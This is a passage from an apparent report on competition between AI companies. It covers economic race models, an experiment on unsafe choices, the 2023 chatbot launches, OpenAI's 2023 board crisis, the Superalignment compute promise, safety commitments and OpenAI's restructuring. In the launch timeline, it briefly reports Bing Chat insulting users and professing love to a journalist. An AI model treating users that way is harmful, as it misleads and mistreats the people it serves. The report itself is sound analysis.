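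UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in the race, since a common rule lets them slow down without falling behind. But a company might also ask for a rule because it burdens rivals more than itself.

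In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest more in safety as well as speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when many firms are competing but increase it when there are few. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by credibly committing to more caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down. The same commitment would fail in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader that chooses a safety level above Δ/e gives the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

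*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the same economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and have no direct downside, but if any player's technology passes an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would continue only if the odds were below about three in a million. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could calculate such odds so exactly, and points out that an early hydrogen bomb test released about 250% of the energy its designers had calculated.

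In this model, the danger depends only on the least careful player. Anyone more careful gives up strength without making the world safer, so all players settle on the same restrictions. The player who most wants to win determines how loose these are. Suppose every player would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe only in return for a 10% chance of winning. Polborn's formula gives the resulting risk. In the formula, α measures how much a small advantage in strength improves the odds of winning.

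| Number of players | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Races between two rivals are the least safe. With more players, a little extra strength is less likely to beat all the others, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each of them. Still, the number of players matters much less here than α does. A single developer would be safer than any of these races because it has nobody to beat. The table shows the most careful outcome the players can sustain, but in the model it is also always possible that everyone drops all restrictions because everyone else has.

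The 2025 and 2026 models differ in what must be given up for safety. In the 2026 model, by Polborn and his co-authors, safety competes with speed for a fixed pool of resources, and adding firms splits that pool further. In the 2025 model, the only drawback of restraint is lost strength, and there is no pool to divide.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. Each player bears the same loss whether it or a rival deploys first, so the loss cancels out when the player chooses its timing. The same is true in the example of the two firms. A firm faces the expected loss of 80 whether it stays or leaves, so only the 30 it might win affects its decision, and it would stay even if the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever wins. If a company believes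 its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the loss no longer cancels out, and fear of catastrophe gives the company another reason to race.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are alike. But competition can also make firms wait so they can learn for free from a rival's experiments, and then too few enter the market. A developer with large compute commitments would find it hard to wait.

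### When customers pay for safety

In most of these models, a company gives up speed or strength for safety. But for a company that sells AI to businesses, safety may be part of what the customer is buying. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of competing travel agencies that use one provider's model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The agencies then bargain with it over the price, add training of their own and compete for customers. Each additional piece of training data reduces accidents by less than the one before. If the exponent in the formula is 0.5, four times as much data would halve the cost of accidents that training can prevent.

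Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, the reverse of a race to the bottom. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so some of the profit it gains is profit they lose. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves less to gain from investing, and total safety investment can fall when competition rises from a low level.

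The provider has a different problem. Its training makes the model safer for every agency, but it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that extra training costs 10 and saves each of five agencies 4, or 20 in total. If the provider can bargain for 40% of that saving, it earns 8, which is less than the training costs. It therefore does not invest, even though the industry as a whole would save more than it spent. The agencies would be willing to pay the full 10 between them, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others.

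*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also notes that safety work is hard to separate from product improvements. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is both unsafe and a poor product, and the business paying for it will notice within weeks.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks. The travel agency model leaves them out, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says companies neglect them. Customers cannot see that a safeguard has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. They may even prefer a harmful product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of recommendation algorithms, whose addictive content spread widely despite healthy competition between the companies that used them.

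Reputation strengthens the case for safety because customers remember. In the earlier example, a company skipped a safeguard that cost 10 and saved it 4. If customer loyalty means the company saves 4 every year for three years, it saves 12, which is more than the safeguard cost. Most of the race models leave out reputation because they end when somebody wins. But a company under pressure to survive and win the market may not be able to wait three years for the savings. Customers also have to trace a harm to the company that caused it, which is easier for a faulty chatbot than for a fraud that somebody committed with an AI model's help.

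### Which assumptions decide the result

| Model | What safety costs | Who suffers a failure | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Speed | Every team | Usually more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that could buy speed | Every firm | More danger |
| Polborn | Competitive strength | Every player | Less danger beyond two players |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Money only | Mainly the business that uses the AI | Mixed, among the provider's customers |

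Whether competition leads to a race to the bottom or a race to the top depends mostly on the cost of safety. Both descriptions fit parts of AI development. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. An extra month of testing mainly delays the release, and refusing to release a model gives up the revenue from it. Competition should therefore encourage reliability training and discourage extra testing and refusals to release, even at the same company in the same year.

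The models also differ on how much the winner takes. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, and in Polborn's model the risk rises steeply as a small advantage becomes more decisive. The present market for AI services doesn't look winner-take-all, since several developers sell similar models and customers can buy from more than one. But many people in the industry expect AGI to put one company far ahead, and they may take risks now for that reason. Their expectation would be enough to produce the race even if it turned out to be wrong.

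None of the race models includes people who bear a risk but have no part in the race. Every participant in the models fears being harmed by a disaster, yet the participants still invest too little in safety. With real companies, some of the harm also falls on outsiders, which gives the companies a further reason to take risks.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company that develops a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

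| Player's choice | Points if rival plays Safe | Points if rival plays Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

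These rules reward a tiny lead. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player faces only a 10% chance of a setback and so expects about 99. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each expects only about 7 in the 90% group. In the 10% group, each would expect 61, slightly more than if both had chosen Safe, so an unsafe race leaves both players worse off only when the risk is high.

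Participants in every group often chose Unsafe. Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 60% were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those facing 90%, and participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

They then explored what else might explain the 2,888 choices that participants made after the opening round. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor. In their fullest analysis, if a participant had just played Safe in a level race, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

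The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded participants' opening moves (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

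Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated players who used four simple strategies and copied the successful ones. Always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. Opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival did best at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying the rival did best at 90%. The simulation matched the experiment best when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, so it shows that such strategies could produce the results, but not that participants used them.

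The experiment provides little evidence about whether competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. The researchers also warn that their estimates are associations and may not show what caused participants' choices. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Real developers can pass part of the harm on to the public, which might make them less careful than the participants, but they also have boards, regulators and reputations to consider.

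### Can talk of a race create one?

Companies may respond to what they expect their rivals to do as well as to what their rivals have done. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race could undermine cooperation on responsible development. Rhetoric cannot have this effect in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where being fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, but it can in the version of the earlier example where care is the best answer to care. There, a company that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be careful will be careful too. If a few speeches about winning the race lower that estimate to 60%, it switches to being fast. The rival reasons the same way, and both earn 5 instead of 8, although only their beliefs about each other have changed.

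*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, so a country or company that races may be acting against its own interests. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how much a racer gains when its rival is careful. If the first to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, the gain would be so large that racing would be the better choice even for those certain that their rivals would be careful.

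Public rhetoric can also raise enmity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites warnings that a company with a decisive lead could turn its economic power into a world dictatorship, and suggests treating the people who run AI companies as basically rational actors who believe that the winner will decide humanity's fate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, raising enmity from 0.3 to 1 takes a leader with a lead of 0.3 from complete safety to a 70% chance of disaster. But public rhetoric cannot be the whole cause, since OpenAI's founders were already planning in private emails in 2017 how to outdo their rivals.

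## 2022 to 2024: competing product launches and the first safety promises

Until late 2022, the laboratories competed mainly for researchers, chips and scientific results. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use, and the laboratories began to compete for users as well.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

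### Google and Microsoft answer ChatGPT

Google had pioneered some of the research behind chatbots, but it earned most of its money from advertisements, especially those beside search results. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a page of links, which leaves less room for advertisements. Fortune recounts that users called ChatGPT "a Google killer" within hours. Until then, falling behind another laboratory had mostly hurt Google's prestige, but now it threatened the company's main business.

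In December, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams to new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald described Google's plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. On 1 February, Fortune (2023) quoted a Google spokesperson saying the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe". Five days later, the company announced its chatbot, Bard.

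| Date | Launch | Faults known at release or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | OpenAI warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and opens it to selected testers | Google's own advertisement showed Bard making a factual error |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens Bing Chat to a first group of users | In long conversations it insulted users and told a journalist that it loved him |
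| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | OpenAI reported that it still invented facts and made errors of reasoning |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the US and UK | Google warned that it could give wrong or offensive answers |

John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent Alphabet, later said Google had considered Bard too immature to show in public before it changed its strategy. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* adds that some reports had expected a launch in May, though nobody outside Google knew the original schedule. Hennessy's remark is good evidence that a rival's success changed Google's decision about releasing Bard, as the race models predict.

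But the faults were mostly embarrassing rather than dangerous, and some of them quickly hurt the companies. Competition had rushed the products out, and fear of embarrassment then helped to improve them. In the advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Ten days after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft limited it to five questions per conversation.

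Microsoft had strong financial reasons to hurry. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury in Musk's case about its investments in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023. They totalled $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023 (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In return, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology (though OpenAI could also sell its own), the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI, and a part in "major decisions" that affected sales. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns, about seven times what it had invested.

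### GPT-4 and the end of detailed publication

Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI did not announce until five weeks after Bing Chat's launch. Members of the public were therefore using GPT-4 before OpenAI had published its account of the model's risks.

That account, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), gave the model's exam results and discussed its dangers at length. It left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and the amount of computing used, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Three years earlier, OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3 and described its training in detail.

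Safety is a plausible reason for hiding a training method, since a careless company or a hostile state could copy it. It is a weaker reason for hiding the model's size, which a competitor could use to work out what budget it needs but which wouldn't help anyone write a computer virus. OpenAI could reply that helping competitors catch up would speed up a dangerous race, but the same argument would justify keeping any trade secret in the name of safety.

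OpenAI did explain that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also promised further details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Other researchers had to guess how the model was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), for instance, speculated from the model's behaviour that GPT-4 combined several specialised networks.

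### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman and Greg Brockman were also on the board. The other four directors voted for the dismissal: Toner, Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

They had the legal power to do this. The nonprofit controlled the company, and Fortune (2023) noted that outside investors had a share of the profits but no control. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

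The directors explained most of their reasons only years later, in court. Sutskever had written the other directors a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing safe AGI. Toner said there was no single cause, only "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But it depended on executives keeping the board informed, and the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

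Altman denied this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of misunderstandings. The jury did not decide whose account of November 2023 was right. It found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, Bloomberg Law reported.

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only when it happened. Within 24 hours it had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Brockman resigned in protest. On Sunday 19 November the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft, which also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

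By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and that the three directors still holding out resign. Sutskever had already changed sides. The employees also had money at stake, because an upcoming share sale would let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* reported that staff and investors feared a mass departure would damage the sale.

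Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Texts published by GeekWire show that Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives before he returned. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored him. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem.

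### Why the board gave way

On one reading, capital overrode the board. OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, and perhaps close the company, but they could not stop the work, because Microsoft had a licence to the technology, the computers to run it and the money to hire the staff. Nadella testified that if OpenAI collapsed, "it all just doesn't disappear." Sutskever said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. A board that exists to make AI safe gains little if it drives its staff to continue the same work at a company it does not control.

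Alternatively, the directors may have lost because they did not explain themselves. Nadella called their conduct "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors accused Altman of dishonesty without giving OpenAI's employees a single example. Some employees might have refused to sign if they had read Sutskever's report. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, could have supported part of it. She later testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

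Both readings are partly right. Investors had no vote that could reverse the decision, and their lobbying had failed by Monday night. The staff's threat to leave was much harder to resist. The board's silence helps explain why almost everyone signed, and the threat was believable because Microsoft's offer meant 747 people could leave without having to look for work. A fuller explanation from the board might have divided the staff, but they would still have had an interest in the share sale, and Microsoft could still have hired them.

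The directors had the power to stop, but they saw too little of what happened inside the company and published almost nothing of what they saw. They also had little organisational support. Nadella knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

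### Superalignment and the promised 20%

Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike also led a safety team at OpenAI that competed with products for chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

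The promise could mean very different amounts of compute, even though it sounds exact. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by that July, the promise could mean 200 chips in each of the four years, or a total of 200 chip-years, which is 50 chips a year. OpenAI could also have left most of the compute until the last year. And since the promise covered only compute secured "to date", that compute would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the company tripled its chips every year, 200 chips would be 20% of the total in the first year and less than 1% in the fourth.

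Six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

OpenAI seems not to have meant to keep its promise, since it refused chips to the main team working on the problem while that team was far below its share. Strictly speaking, it may not have broken its word, because the four years had barely begun and it had promised the compute to the problem as a whole, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

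Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for it. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would make the crisis less important as a cause and competition from other projects more important.

Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Brockman replied that they would concentrate on rigorous tests of models under development rather than theories about controlling future ones. The two sides disagreed about method as well as money, and testing also helps commercially by improving the next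 product.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who broke it could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While the clause applied, the people best placed to report a broken safety promise could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

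### What companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, sixteen days after announcing Superalignment, OpenAI joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft in making eight broader, voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, including promises to have insiders and outsiders attack the companies' models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft, and publish reports on what new models could and could not do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

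Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that only matched GPT-4 had no obligations under them. Eight more companies signed in September, and for them the White House set the threshold at each company's own best model instead.

The text of the White House commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out. Wang, Huang and colleagues later did some of that auditing from outside the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest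 at 13%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence. Wang and her co-authors acknowledge that a company may guard its models well and sensibly keep the details secret. Its score could then be too low. Scores can also be too high. For example, a company could earn the point for advancing AI safety research while refusing its safety researchers the chips they asked for.

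### The first safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy to set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop. The White House commitments had not set one. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December, a month after the board crisis, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. All three have since revised their policies.

| First version | How it graded danger | When the company would hold back |
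|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories | It would pause training if a model might reach a level whose safeguards were not ready |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical | It would not release a model still above medium after safeguards, or develop further one still above high |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks | It would put development or release on hold, or add other protective steps, if its safeguards were not ready |

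The policies gave safety staff specific commitments to cite as a launch date approached, but each company still tested and judged its own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's policy went a little further by letting its board reverse executives' decisions, though relying on the board was risky a month after Altman's return.

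Through 2024, none of the three companies announced that a model had reached a threshold that required the company to hold back. The policies took testing and staff time, but had not yet kept any of the companies from releasing a product.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments tried to turn these separate policies into a common standard. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This was an early sign that safety promises are unreliable when the company making them also controls the access needed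 to check them.

A second summit followed in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the day Kahn published his findings about Superalignment, the British and South Korean governments announced that OpenAI and 15 other companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included several companies from outside the United States, among them Samsung, Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

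Each company would define the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable, test whether its models came near it, and explain in advance what it would do. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The promise to stop was much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company would set its own threshold, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and assess its own models against it. A company could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. It could also withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would harm the company more than it benefited society. The agreement included no penalty for breaking the promise. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific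 review prepared for the summit, welcomed the agreement but told Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

A company that broke its commitments therefore risked mainly its reputation, and only if outsiders could recognise the breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks that 12 developers had published after Seoul and found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have promised far more without exceeding what competitors had already accepted.

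## 2024 to 2025: investors' conditions and the restructuring of OpenAI

The nonprofit's board controlled who ran OpenAI and what legal form it took, and investors had no vote on either. But in October 2024 and March 2025, investors offered OpenAI billions of dollars on terms that became much worse if it kept its existing structure. The board could still refuse to restructure, but it knew in advance how much refusing would cost.

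### Money with a deadline

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) lists Thrive Capital as the lead investor and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank among the others. OpenAI told investors it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

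News reports described different consequences if OpenAI missed the deadline. Axios reported that investors could ask for their money back. Sources quoted in The Star's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024) said investors could instead renegotiate the valuation. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the money would turn into debt. These accounts are compatible because the investors held convertible notes, which remain debt unless they convert into shares.

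Missing the deadline would have hurt OpenAI whether the investors asked for their money back or renegotiated. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.6 billion and a loss of over $5 billion in 2024, so by October 2026 it would probably have spent the $6.6 billion. To repay the investors, it would have had to find new ones, who would have known about the missed deadline. If the investors had renegotiated, they might have halved the valuation at which they bought in. Their $6.6 billion would then have bought about 8.4% of the company instead of 4.2%, at the expense of the other owners, including employees.

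SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made a larger sum depend on an earlier deadline. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which it planned to pass up to $10 billion on to co-investors. Under the schedule in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April. It would get up to $30 billion more in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" (the order in which a company's profits flow to its owners) by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. Otherwise, the December payment would be only $10 billion. Missing the deadline could cost OpenAI $20 billion, about three times what it had raised in October 2024.

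According to NBC Miami, SoftBank's condition increased the pressure on OpenAI to complete its for-profit conversion. The deadline did add pressure, but the condition SoftBank published covered only how OpenAI distributed its profits and did not mention the nonprofit's control. OpenAI could therefore satisfy SoftBank by removing the limits on investors' returns, even if the nonprofit stayed in charge.

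The deadline also gave leverage to anyone who could delay the restructuring. OpenAI needed the agreement of Microsoft and California's attorney general. A lawsuit by the attorney general could easily have held up the restructuring for a year, which might have cost OpenAI $20 billion, so the company had good reason to offer concessions instead of fighting.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under OpenAI's first plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would stop overseeing it. The nonprofit would become a separate charity with a stake in the company and would run what OpenAI called "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". With its wealth, the charity could do a great deal of good in those fields, but it would have no power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

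Some critics objected to the price. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports that the nonprofit would get a stake worth around $37.5 billion, about 24% of the company at the October valuation. Other accounts put the proposed share lower. In return, the nonprofit would give up its control of the company and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Control of a company that might build AGI is very hard to price fairly, and someone who thinks the nonprofit's control protects the public might not want it sold at any price.

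Others objected that OpenAI's assets were held for a charitable purpose. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect those assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles.

Elon Musk went to court to stop the conversion. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it before a trial because she considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* also reported that she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake and the harm an unlawful conversion could do.

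The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, were in a stronger position than any of these critics. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round, and hired her own financial adviser.

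In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its first plan. Under the new one, the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. The Delaware department attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but its claim is plausible because the two had clearer authority than any other opponent to sue OpenAI on behalf of the charity.

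OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Jennings said in a statement that she did not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors supplied $11 billion, which brought the total to $41 billion.

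SoftBank's condition therefore changed how OpenAI divides its profits but did not end the nonprofit's control. Investors may never have cared much about control, as long as the nonprofit didn't use it against them.

### Shares in place of the profit cap

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, or about 26% of the new company. Microsoft received about 27%, worth about $135 billion, well above the $92 billion return it had aimed for in early 2023. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, approximately. SoftBank's share was about 11% after its December payment.

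These are ordinary shares without a limit on returns. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit received whatever was left once investors had reached their caps, but now it receives a fixed share of all returns. OpenAI never published all its caps, so the table uses an illustrative combined cap of $500 billion for investors and employees.

| Total value paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
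|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is enormously successful. It also holds a warrant (a right to receive more shares) tied to a tenfold rise in OpenAI's value over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so the last figure could be higher.

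The change also affects incentives, because investors' gains are no longer capped. The Foundation is now a shareholder too. If it holds back a profitable model, its stake loses value and it has less money for its charitable work.

The Foundation's percentage can also shrink. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that investors had committed another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of it buys new shares and the Foundation buys none, the Foundation's 26% falls to about 22%. SoftBank is contributing $30 billion and expects to own about 13% (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). Investors are still setting conditions. About $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised depends on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round, Lifting Valuation to $852 Billion*.

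The Foundation's formal control rests on a separate class of shares, called Class N, so dilution does not weaken it. Only the holder of these shares appoints the company's directors, however small its share of the profits.

### What the attorneys general obtained

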